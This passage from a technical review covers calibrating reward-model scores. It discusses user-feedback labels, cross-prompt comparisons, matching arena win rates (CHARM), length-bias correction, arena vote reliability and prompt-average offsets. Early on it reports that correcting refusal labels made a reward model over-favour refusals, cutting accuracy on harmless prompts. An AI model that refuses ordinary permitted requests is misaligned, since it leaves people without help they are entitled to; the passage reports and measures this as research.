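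Some of the labels may reflect gpt-oss-120b's standard of quality rather than users' opinions. When a user's message was unclear, the instructions allowed the language model to judge the response's quality, marking a very good one as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection.

### When users penalise the right answer

Clear user feedback can also mislead a reward model. People often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request, and a model trained on their complaints learns that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to look for justified refusals among the negative reactions, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset.

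Correcting these few hundred labels raised the rate at which the 4-billion-parameter model preferred a correct refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But the model then favoured refusals too often, and its accuracy on harmless prompts, where the helpful response is the right choice, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

The corrected score no longer measures user satisfaction alone, because the developers overruled users on refusals. That seems reasonable for safety, but it means the absolute standard is partly the developers' own. The same issue could arise wherever users reward something other than quality, such as when they thank a chatbot for a confident answer without knowing it is false.

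Drawing training data from more users may help with errors that differ from person to person. Peng and colleagues built pairs of equally sized training sets, one with ten times as many users as the other, and found that the set with more users consistently produced a better reward model. Adding users would not correct a bias that most of them share, such as a dislike of refusals.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

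The third kind of data also comes from people choosing between two responses, but the responses can answer different prompts. In the earlier example, the responses to prompt A scored 6 and 5, and those to prompt B scored 1 and −1. If 73% of people prefer B's first response to A's second, B's first response should score 6, because a 73% preference corresponds to a gap of 1. The offset for B must therefore rise by 5, which gives its responses scores of 6 and 4.

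One such comparison links two prompts, and a chain of them can link a whole dataset. Once all the prompts are linked, the scores are comparable and only a single constant added to all of them remains undetermined. A developer can account for that constant when setting the threshold, but a score of zero still has no inherent meaning. To learn which scores are acceptable, the developer would need to label some responses as good or bad, though a modest number of labels could be enough for all the prompts.

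Sun and colleagues also study training a classifier on each response separately to predict whether it won its comparison. The classifier's log-odds become the score. This loss does determine the offset, because it depends on individual scores. But if every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, half of the responses to each prompt count as good, even if all of them are terrible. With comparisons across prompts, responses to a prompt that the language model handles well can win most of the time.

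Sun and colleagues' main argument for cross-prompt comparisons is that they make labels more accurate. In their model of annotators' reliability, about 67.5% of same-prompt labels are correct if the reliability k and the standard deviation of a prompt's true scores are both 1. If the average quality of responses also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, cross-prompt pairs have wider gaps in quality, and 72.5% of their labels are correct. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions, cross-prompt labels are on average at least as accurate as same-prompt ones.

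They tested the idea on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from six language models. In place of the annotators, they used an existing "golden" reward model and added noise to its judgments that caused more mistakes when two responses had similar scores. They trained each new reward model on 40,000 comparisons, either within prompts or across them. They then used it to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt and scored the chosen responses with the golden model.

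Cross-prompt training gave better winners for both datasets. The gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. To get such pairs, the team ranked ten responses per prompt with the golden model and kept the middle two. Same-prompt comparisons of these pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, but cross-prompt comparisons still worked. When the team kept the best and worst of the ten instead, the advantage shrank, but cross-prompt training did no evident harm. Randomly sampled pairs had score gaps close to those of the similar pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference datasets could benefit from cross-prompt training.

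These experiments measured how well the reward models ranked responses to the same prompt, so they don't show whether scores became comparable across prompts. If the golden model learned from same-prompt pairs, its scores also include an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and a new model trained on its cross-prompt labels would learn those offsets as if they were differences in quality.

Unlike people, the simulated annotators were also as reliable when comparing a poem with a proof as when comparing two poems with the same score gap. In the example above, the benefit disappears if annotators' reliability falls by about 30% on cross-prompt pairs, since the share of correct labels then drops back to 67.5%. Comparing only related kinds of prompt might keep the task manageable, with poems linked to stories, stories to essays and essays to explanations, but errors would add up along the chain.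 If each link had an independent error of 0.2 in the score, the offset between kinds ten links apart would have an error of about 0.6.

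## Matching arena win rates and correcting for response length

Public arenas have collected millions of votes between responses from known language models. Under the fourth view of calibration, reward-model scores should reproduce the win rates from these votes. If voters prefer one language model's responses to another's 60% of the time, the reward model should give the first model's responses a 60% chance of winning on average over many prompts.

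### Language models that reward models overrate

*CHARM* first checked how close reward models already come to this target. It used five reward models to score the responses in AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with stored responses from many language models, then compared each language model's average score with its arena score.

Language models with higher arena scores generally got higher average rewards, but some got far higher rewards than expected from their arena scores. One was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's Gemma 2 tuned with SimPO, a method similar to DPO. All the overrated models had undergone this kind of preference tuning. The team suspects that shared training methods or datasets explain the pattern.

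To measure the problem, *CHARM* defines the Mismatch Degree (MD):

MD = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P),

where P is the win rate that the arena scores imply and P̂ is the win rate according to the reward model. The denominator is the largest possible error, so MD runs from 0 to 1.

Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO had an arena score of 1216 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had 1273, so by the Elo formula Gemma should win 42% of the time. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a popular reward model, the MD for this pair was 0.639, which means it gave Gemma a win rate of about 79%.

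### Shifting the scores and relabelling the pairs

*CHARM* corrects the win rate by adding a constant Δ, here called the model offset, to every score of the overrated language model. It chooses the Δ that brings the average Bradley-Terry probability as close as possible to the arena's win rate:

mean of σ(r(x, y_O) + Δ − r(x, y_R)) ≈ P,

where y_O is the overrated model's response to prompt x and y_R is the reference model's response.

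Suppose Gemma leads GPT-4o-mini by 3, 1 and 0.5 on three prompts and trails by 1 on a fourth. The average probability that Gemma wins is 64%. A model offset of −1.3 changes the gaps to 1.7, −0.3, −0.8 and −2.3, and the average falls to 42%. Gemma now has the higher score on one prompt instead of three.

A reward model normally receives only the text of a response, without the name of the language model that wrote it, so a developer cannot keep adding Δ. *CHARM* instead retrained the reward model. It sampled 20,000 prompts from an existing preference dataset, generated a response to each from both language models, and labelled the response with the higher adjusted score as preferred. It then trained the reward model on these pairs for one epoch. For comparison, it also trained a copy on labels from the unadjusted scores.

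### What the retraining changed

The team tested the accuracy of each version on RM-Bench, where style can mislead a reward model:

| Reward model | MD before | Original accuracy | After unadjusted labels | After adjusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
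| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

Accuracy rose by 0.74 points on average and by 1.6 for Skywork, which gained 5.2 points on chat prompts. BTRM, which had the least mismatch to correct, lost 0.3 points. The copies trained on unadjusted labels are the fairer comparison because they had the same extra training. The average gain over those copies was 0.64 points, and the Mistral model gained nothing.

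The method helps most when the mismatch is large. When the team repeated the procedure for Skywork with 11 pairs of language models, the correlation between a pair's MD and the gain in accuracy was 0.747. Skywork's win rates also moved closer to the arena's for two language models that were not used in the retraining.

Arena scores change as votes come in, but the method uses only the gap between two of them. A later leaderboard had Gemma at 1278 and GPT-4o-mini at 1316, which raised the target win rate from 42% to 45%. Skywork's accuracy after retraining was almost the same, at 71.4.

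Training directly on arena votes worked much worse. After one epoch on a public set of about 55,000 arena battles, Skywork's accuracy fell to 60.4 and its MD was still 0.459, compared with 0.03 under *CHARM*. *CHARM* points out that such datasets contain few battles involving any particular overrated model, whereas an arena score also draws on battles against other opponents. That explains the remaining mismatch but not the fall in accuracy, much of which came from safety prompts, where accuracy dropped from 95.9 to 71.7. A possible reason for that drop is that arena voters dislike refusals, as WildChat users did.

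A single model offset also averages over different kinds of prompt. The team used GPT-5 to sort the prompts into six types and found an MD of 0.322 for maths and reasoning but 0.894 for factual questions. Fitting a separate offset for each type raised Skywork's accuracy from 71.4 to 72.3. If the team used the same target for every type, taken from the overall arena scores, they assumed that Gemma is as likely to beat GPT-4o-mini at maths as at creative writing.

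The team also used Skywork to label pairs for DPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested the model on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions. On IFEval's most lenient measure, the model scored 72.1 before DPO, 72.3 after DPO with the original Skywork's labels, and 74.5 with the retrained Skywork's labels. On the strictest measure, DPO with the retrained Skywork's labels raised the score by about 0.9 points.

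Relabelling reversed some preferences about style. With unadjusted scores, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in preferred responses as in rejected ones, and with adjusted scores only 0.61 times as often. The ratio for bold text fell from 1.24 to 0.87. These ratios describe the training labels, so they don't show how strongly the retrained model penalizes emojis. But a reward model that learned the preference in the adjusted labels would have replaced a bias toward emojis with a bias against them.

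### When the average is right but the labels are not

*CHARM* fits an average probability, but trains on labels that record only which score is higher. Suppose an overrated language model scores 1.73 higher than its opponent on every prompt, so the reward model gives it an 85% chance of winning each time, while its arena lead of 100 points implies 64%. Adding an offset of −1.16 to the overrated model's scores reduces every gap to 0.58 and the average probability to 64%. But its score is still higher on every prompt, so it wins 100% of the relabelled pairs, just as it did before the correction. Training on these labels would widen the gaps again.

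With a target of 42%, the adjusted gap would be about −0.3 on every prompt, so the overrated model would lose every pair. No constant can produce a 64% share when all the gaps are equal. A developer could instead use the adjusted probability as a soft label or draw each label at random with that probability. Real score gaps vary, and Skywork's MD of 0.03 after retraining suggests that the problem was small there.

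Even a perfect match with the arena win rates is little evidence that a reward model judges individual responses well. A reward model that gave Gemma a 42% chance of winning on every prompt, regardless of the two responses, would have an MD of zero. Pair calibration has the same weakness, but the arena target averages away more detail because it is only one win rate for each pair of language models.

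The method also does not make scores comparable across prompts. Each language model has a single offset, which applies to its responses on every prompt. Both the fit and the retraining use only pairs of responses to the same prompt, so the prompt offset c(x) stays arbitrary.

### Subtracting the effect of length

*CHARM* corrects for which model wrote a response without identifying the features that the reward model overrates. It had almost no effect on one well-known feature, length, whose ratio was 1.05 before relabelling and 1.06 after. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct for length directly, without retraining or new labels. They assume that a score is the sum of a true score and a bias that depends only on the response's length, and that the bias changes gradually as length increases.

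The method estimates the bias with a local regression. For each response, it

1. takes the responses closest to it in length, for example the nearest third of the dataset;
2. gives more weight to those that are closer;
3. fits a straight line of score against length and reads off the predicted score at this response's length;
4. subtracts that prediction from the response's score.

The method repeats the fit a few times with less weight on outliers. Suppose a response of 1,200 characters scores 3.0 and one of 600 characters scores 2.4, while the fitted line predicts 2.8 and 1.9 at those lengths. Subtracting the predictions gives corrected scores of 0.2 and 0.5, so the shorter response now scores higher.

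On RewardBench, the regression raised the accuracy of 33 Bradley-Terry reward models by about 2.9 points on average. Subtracting 0.001 from the score for each character before applying the regression increased the gain to 3.11 points. The regression alone lowered the accuracy of five models, by about a point at worst. It also cut the average strength of the rank correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

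### When longer answers really are better

The regression uses no human judgements, so it cannot distinguish a bias towards length from real quality that tends to come with length. Huang and colleagues assume that true quality doesn't depend on length on average. If longer answers are more complete, subtracting the effect of length also removes some real differences in quality from the scores.

RewardBench favours such a correction, because always picking the shorter response is right about 60% of the time, and 90% on its hard chat prompts. The best results came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated effect, which makes the reward model favour shorter responses. However, Frick, Li and colleagues found in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* that picking the longer response agrees with arena voters on 59.8% of hard prompts. A correction that improves accuracy on RewardBench could therefore reduce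 agreement with the arena.

The right amount of correction also varies between prompts. A request for a detailed report calls for a longer answer than a request for a date. Huang and colleagues let the developer choose how much of the estimated effect to subtract, and Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, propose a correction that adapts to the case. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a narrower goal, that length should make no difference when correctness is the same. It tests this on school maths problems, where a language model can lengthen a correct answer without making it wrong. That goal is harder to apply to an essay, because adding material usually changes its quality.

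The prompt offset can also distort the regression, because the fit pools responses to different prompts. Suppose essays run to about 2,000 characters and score about 5, trivia answers run to about 200 characters and score about 1, and length makes no difference within either group. On RewardBench, the regression used the nearest 90% of the data for each fit, and a window that wide would make the fitted line rise with length. The correction would then penalise the longer of two essays for a difference that came from the prompts. Fitting score gaps against length differences within each prompt would avoid this, and Huang and colleagues did so when they corrected GPT-4's pairwise judgements.

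Correcting for one feature can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed that a length penalty made a policy overconfident.

### How far to trust arena votes

A correction towards arena win rates can only be as good as the votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, found that crowd votes agreed well with experts' judgements. But voters may differ from other chatbot users because, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out, people choose whether to use the site and whether to vote. Reweighting voters is difficult because the public data contain no demographic information. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) could group them only by the language of their prompts.

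Votes also depend on presentation. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They estimated each feature's effect while holding constant the other measured features and the language models' identities. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise a response's chance from 50% to 52.6%. The same increase was associated with 8% higher odds for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. Emojis had a small positive association with winning, so these votes don't support the reversed preference in *CHARM*'s labels.

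Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 language models by at least ten places but didn't make the ranking a better guide to ability. Across 38 language models, the rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad summary of benchmark results, was 0.717 for the raw ranking and 0.635 for the adjusted one. The adjustment may have removed some differences in quality, which is also a problem with length correction. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

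*CHARM*'s target depends on which ranking it uses. Arena's leaderboard has adjusted for style by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which adjusts its own ratings in a similar way. Adjusted ratings give the chance that one language model beats another when their answers do not differ in style. Real answers do differ, so the default ratings no longer predict how often people vote for one model's answers over another's. A developer who wants to match real votes needs the unadjusted ratings.

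Arena scores may also favour companies that test many versions of a model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A company that publishes only its best-scoring variant benefits partly from luck, because every score contains random error. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. They also submitted two copies of the same language model, which scored 1052 and 1069.

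In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants and that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap. It puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the arena and several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which submits models to it. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena still allows several private variants but marks a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough fresh votes.

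The disagreement matters less for calibration than for the leaderboard. An error of 11 rating points would move a 50% target to 51.6%, and one of 50 points would move it to 57%. Skywork's win rate for Gemma was off by about 37 percentage points, far more than either error could explain. But for language models with similar ratings, an error of 50 points could reverse the direction of the correction.

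Singh and colleagues also found that the arena showed some companies' models much more often than others. The highest daily share of battles for any single model was 34% at Google and OpenAI, but 3.3% at Reka, a smaller company. According to Arena's policy, its regression reweights the battles so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores. Reweighting doesn't add votes, though, so rarely shown models have less certain scores. Scores can also become outdated, because they reflect the prompts and voters of their time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards have risen as language models have improved.

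### Arena ratings for each prompt

An overall arena score hides large differences between prompts. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a prompt and predict a rating for each of 130 language models on that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two models' ratings into a win probability.

The system learned from up to 1.5 million arena votes. It predicts how well each language model is likely to do on a given prompt. Unlike a reward model, it doesn't take the response as input, so it gives the same rating to a good and a bad response from the same language model to that prompt.

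On 41,507 held-out votes, the per-prompt ratings predicted the winner better than the overall leaderboard did, by a margin several times as large as the leaderboard's own improvement over guessing. A router that sent each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted rating reached an arena score of 1389, compared with 1364 for the best single language model available to it.

These results are evidence against using one win rate as the target for every prompt. *CHARM* could instead take its targets from per-prompt ratings, which would show where Gemma deserves a high score and where it does not. Collecting enough votes to rank models on each narrow topic would take much longer. For example, only 0.6% of arena prompts concern the database language SQL, so collecting the 3,000 to 5,000 votes needed for a stable SQL ranking would require about a million votes in total.

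Per-prompt ratings based on ordinary votes have an arbitrary offset for each prompt, as reward-model scores do. Frick, Chen and colleagues determine the offset by using the arena's option to call both responses bad. They apply Rho and Lee's formula for rejecting every response, replacing the responses' scores with the two language models' ratings. The formula predicts that a third of voters will call both responses bad if both ratings are 0, but only 6% will if both are 2. If every language model does badly on a prompt, they therefore all get low ratings on it. Arena votes can supply an absolute standard, but it applies to a language model's typical response to a prompt rather than to individual responses.

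### Do matching win rates make a better reward model?

A reward model can rank language models well and still be poor at choosing between two responses. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* tests both abilities on 16,038 arena votes from 6,120 people, covering 20 language models. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the language models almost exactly as voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.955. But it picked the voter's preferred response 56.6% of the time, less often than the rule based on length. Ranking language models averages over many prompts, which cancels most of the reward model's errors, but best-of-n sampling depends on each choice.

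The best reward model in the test, Athene-RM-70B, picked the preferred response 66.6% of the time. Accuracy varies with the subject. In a smaller set of arena votes, *DualEval* (2026) found that a public reward model matched voters' preferences on 57% of coding prompts and 71% of maths prompts, while a proprietary one reached 74% and 88%.

To see which ability matters in training, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label responses to the same 8,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each set of labels, put the copies in the arena and collected 12,190 votes. A reward model's accuracy on individual pairs was the best predictor of its copy's arena score, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Its ability to rank language models had almost no correlation with that score. The copy trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 1173, no better than the original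 model's 1178, while the one trained with Athene-RM-70B scored 1216.

Nine reward models are too few for a precise estimate, and a true correlation as high as 0.6 could still produce a result near zero. Still, the experiment suggests that *CHARM*'s gains on RM-Bench, which counts correct choices between responses, are better evidence of improvement than the fall in its Mismatch Degree.

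## Whether a prompt's average score carries information about quality

Matching arena win rates doesn't determine each prompt's average score, and the four views differ on how to treat it. In the earlier example, the ten reference responses to prompt A had a mean score of 5.6, and those to prompt B had a mean of −1.4. Reference centering and the win-rate score both discard this seven-point difference. Developers who train on ratings or rejections want the reward model to learn it, because the language model may answer A better than B.

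Same-prompt comparisons provably leave the prompt offset free, so the training data cannot correct a bad offset, but a trained network could still arrive at a useful one. Hasanaliyev and colleagues could partly predict average scores from the prompt, so the averages are not pure noise. The averages could still be wrong in a predictable way, for instance if a reward model gave low scores to every response to a long prompt.

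### A test of pooled selection

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied pooled selection, where the offset affects the result. Their protocol, Poolwise, pools responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed share with the highest scores (30% in the main tests), and averages a separate measure of quality over those responses. Random selection serves as the lower benchmark and sorting by the quality measure itself as the upper one. The protocol reports within-prompt accuracy separately.

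Suppose two sets of scores select sets S and T, of equal size, from the same pool. The difference in quality is

quality(T) − quality(S) = share replaced × (mean quality of responses added − mean quality of responses removed).

The team used three pools:

| Pool | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 378 | 4 | Human rating of helpfulness, from 0 to 4 |
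| RoSE | 500 news articles | 8 summaries | Share of key facts that the summary includes |
| IFEval | 541 | 6 | Whether the response passes an automatic check of its instructions |

HelpSteer is the predecessor of HelpSteer2, and one annotator rated each of its responses. The six main reward models had 7 to 8 billion parameters; three were trained on preferences and three on ratings. For centering, two small language models wrote twelve reference responses to each prompt (six on IFEval).

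### Centering kept the rankings and lowered the quality

On HelpSteer, centering lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six reward models, although it did not change the order of the responses to any prompt:

| Reward model | Training data | Share replaced | Mean rating of responses removed | Mean rating of responses added | Change in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
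| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Preferences | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1) | Preferences | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
| Tulu 3 | Preferences | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| URM | Ratings | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
| DPA | Ratings | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

Random selection gave a mean rating of 2.83, raw scores gave 3.20 to 3.33, and sorting by the ratings gave 3.73. Centering removed about three quarters of Skywork V2's advantage over random selection and about a seventh of DPA's. The loss appeared whether the team kept 10% of the pool or 70%.

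The two Skywork models lost the most from centering. Their average scores for each prompt evidently carried information about helpfulness, although preference training does not determine each prompt's offset. Out of 454 selected responses, centering removed 29 to 102 from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses and added 28 to 91 to the third with the worst-rated responses.

Results were mostly similar on the other pools. On IFEval, the pass rate of the selected responses fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On RoSE, the share of key facts fell by up to 5 points for five models and barely changed for ArmoRM. Centering also lowered HelpSteer ratings for two language models prompted as judges, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 points for Claude Haiku 5.5.

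A few reference responses give a noisy estimate of a prompt's average score, but this noise explains only part of the loss. The team checked by centering each HelpSteer response on the other responses to its prompt. The loss was 0.19 to 0.30 points with one response as the baseline and 0.14 to 0.21 with three. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of responses still left a loss of 0.10 to 0.17.

The loss also depends on the choice of references. With six references from a different language model, Phi-3.5-mini, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 points, less than with six from either of the original two models. A developer with better-matched references might lose less, but none of the reference sets made centering better than raw scores.

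The results don't show that the offset is accurate, because centering removes more than the offset. If a score is a response's quality plus the prompt offset, the reference mean is the references' average quality plus the same offset, and subtracting it removes both. On an easy prompt that almost any language model answers well, good responses then score near zero. Centering can therefore hurt even if the offset is random, as long as the offset is small compared with real differences in quality between prompts.

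### Trying to keep only the useful part

A developer could try to give the prompt's average less weight instead of removing it. The team fitted

predicted rating = a + b₁ · (score − reference mean) + b₂ · reference mean.

Equal weights give the same selection as raw scores, and b₂ = 0 gives the same selection as centering. When the team fitted the weights on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half, the results differed from those of raw scores by −0.011 to +0.018 points. The best of several other calibrators gained 0.024 points, which was within the margin of error.

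Another version used only prompt-level information, so it could not distinguish between responses to the same prompt. For the two Skywork models, it selected responses with mean ratings of 3.05 and 3.15, compared with 2.94 and 2.95 for centred scores. For these models, knowing which prompts tended to have good responses was more useful than knowing which responses beat their references.

The team also estimated the remaining room for improvement by keeping each reward model's ranking within every prompt but using the human ratings to decide how many top responses to take from each prompt. This would raise the mean rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points compared with using raw scores. Perfecting the rankings as well would add only another 0.04 to 0.06. Most of the potential gain therefore comes from choosing better between prompts, though some of it reflects luck in individual ratings that no reward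 model could predict.

### Training the average on ratings

Instead of accepting whatever average a network settles on, a developer can train it. Let e be the error on a response, its score minus its human rating. For a group of n responses to one prompt, the ordinary regression loss splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − mean error)² + (mean score − mean rating)².

The first part depends only on differences within the prompt, and the second determines the prompt's average. If two responses have ratings of 3 and 1 but scores of 5 and 3, the first part is 0 because the gap is right, and the second is 4 because both scores are two points too high.

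Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One used the full loss, one replaced each prompt's mean rating with that of another prompt, and one dropped the second part. They repeated this at two model sizes, with five training runs per version, and tested the results on 1,123 other prompts:

| Model size | Target for the average | Mean rating of selected responses | Within-prompt accuracy |
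|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | From another prompt | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | None | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | From another prompt | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | None | 3.202 | 74.2% |

The correct averages gave the best selection in every matched set of runs. At the larger size, their gain over random selection was about 30% larger than with no target. The versions without a target had the highest within-prompt accuracy, so choosing a model by that measure would have made pooled selection worse.

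The correct targets probably also changed the gaps between responses, because the larger model trained on them still did better after centering, which removes the offset. The experiment therefore shows that supervising the average improves pooled selection, but not that the whole improvement comes from the offset.

A second experiment used 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and included a Bradley-Terry model. At the larger size, responses selected across HelpSteer prompts had a mean rating of 3.22 when the model was trained on ratings with correct averages, and 3.04 when it was trained with Bradley-Terry. When each model instead picked the best of four responses to the same prompt, the difference was only 0.016 points, within the margin of error.

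Training on an absolute scale does not guarantee an advantage on other data. WildReward, which Peng and colleagues trained on users' reactions, was better at ordering WildChat responses across prompts but had no such advantage on HelpSteer. The HelpSteer responses it selected had a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of the six main models, and half of those models were trained without absolute labels. Centering WildReward's scores lowered its mean rating by 0.165 points.

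### Where the average misleads

The same research also gives reason to distrust raw averages. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six reward models' scores, but an estimated −1% of the variance in human ratings. (The estimate subtracts the variation expected by chance, so it can fall slightly below zero.) According to the human ratings, two responses to the same prompt were no more alike in quality than two responses to different prompts.

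The human figure may be too low because HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which could have led them to exaggerate the contrast. On HelpSteer, where the ratings were independent, the human share was 0.26, or roughly 0.3 to 0.55 after various adjustments for annotators' inconsistency. The shares for 18 reward models and prompted judges ranged from 0.45 to 0.65. The models and judges appear to exaggerate differences between prompts, but some of those differences are real.

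The team tested how well the averages tracked quality by comparing each prompt's mean reward-model score on half of its HelpSteer responses with the mean human rating of the other half. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the reward models captured much of what was predictable. On HelpSteer2, the correlations were close to zero for both reward models and human ratings.

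Much of the variation in scores between prompts does not depend on the prompt's text. When the team replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, responses written for the same original prompt still tended to get similar scores. But the full correlation between mean scores and mean ratings on HelpSteer fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The part of the average score that tracked rated quality therefore depended on the reward model having the real prompt as input.

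Some of the remaining variation in average scores between prompts looks like bias. On single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, all 17 models tested gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings hardly differed between long and short prompts, and for ten of the models the difference was clearly larger than in the human ratings.

Centering should work best on HelpSteer2, because its human ratings show no differences between prompts that centering could remove. Yet centering did not improve the mean rating of the selected responses for any of the six models. The mean rating changed little for the two Skywork models and fell by 0.13 to 0.24 points for the other four. This test is weak because each prompt had only two responses, and each served as the other's baseline. A fairer test would use twelve separate reference responses per prompt.

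Raw averages also make fixed thresholds unreliable. A threshold that kept 30% of one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% of the other half. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models and 32% to 33% for the sixth, Skywork v0.2.

The mean rating of the selected responses changed less than their number, from 3.17–3.38 on the original HelpSteer half to 3.19–3.39 on HelpSteer2. However, the share rated below 2 rose from 0.4–3.1% to 3.4–8.5%. A developer who needs a fixed amount of data should reset the threshold for each dataset. One who needs to exclude bad responses should also check a sample by hand, because the share of bad responses can rise even when the average barely changes.

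### Good overall agreement, poor choices within a prompt

Information about prompts can also make a scorer look better than it is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four responses to each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's averages from both. Choosing the response the judge scored highest for each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

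Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Those shares determine how much each kind of agreement contributes to the overall correlation:

overall correlation = √(0.74 × 0.81) · correlation between prompt averages + √(0.26 × 0.19) · correlation within prompts.

The second term is 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.06. Almost all of the 0.47 therefore came from agreement about which prompts had better responses, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

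Ties explain part of the poor result. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in two thirds of pairs. Most reward models produce finer scores, so they may do better. But in a follow-up test, all five judges had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. For GPT-5.2, the most accurate, the correlations were 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts. The two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30, on maths problems with right-or-wrong labels, where differences between prompts accounted for only 30% of the variance in labels.

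Landesberg calibrated the five judges' scores with isotonic regression, which raised their overall correlations by about 23% on average. The quality of their choices was almost unchanged, because isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores.

The labels came from an earlier evaluation pipeline, and Landesberg treats them as proxies for quality. Some of the variation between prompts could therefore be error shared by the labels and the judge. Even then, a single overall correlation cannot show whether a scorer is good at best-of-n, and the matched training runs demonstrated that within-prompt accuracy cannot show whether it is good at pooled selection.

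### When to keep, remove or retrain the average

The evidence favours keeping each prompt's raw average score when selecting the highest-quality responses from a mixed pool. If ratings are available for similar data, training the average on them is better still. The evidence for retraining comes from small models and helpfulness ratings, but retraining helped at both model sizes and in both rating datasets.

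Removing a prompt's average score does not change the result of best-of-n, but it is worth doing in reinforcement learning because it reduces noise. It should also help when a developer compares policies that have answered different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by giving five policies different sets of prompts and ranking them by average score. Removing each prompt's average made no clear difference to how well the rankings agreed with a language model judge's.

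It is still unclear whether better pooled selection produces a better policy. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a language model trained to evaluate responses, reports that filtering the training data with reward models clearly beat using random subsets of the same size on some datasets and helped less on others. That comparison did not include centred scores.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried both filters in a preliminary experiment. The two filtered datasets shared only 30% of their combined contents, yet policies trained on them with DPO each won just 50% to 51% of comparisons against the starting model. The judges were also unreliable, giving a consistent verdict on at most 27% of prompts when the team swapped the order of the two responses. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the filters differ in effect.

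The highest-rated responses may not make the best training data. Selecting by raw score favours prompts that already have good responses, and a policy may learn less from those than from harder prompts. Centering the scores shifts the selection towards harder prompts but also includes worse responses.

A larger version of the filtering experiment could settle this. It would train policies on four equally large datasets, three selected by raw scores, centred scores and scores with retrained averages, and a fourth with the same number of responses from every prompt. People would then compare the policies' responses to new prompts. About 4,900 independent judgements would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50%. The same people could also rate the training responses that only one of the raw and centred filters kept, which would show whether any difference between the policies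 came from response quality or from the mix of prompts.

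## Whose preferences the probability describes

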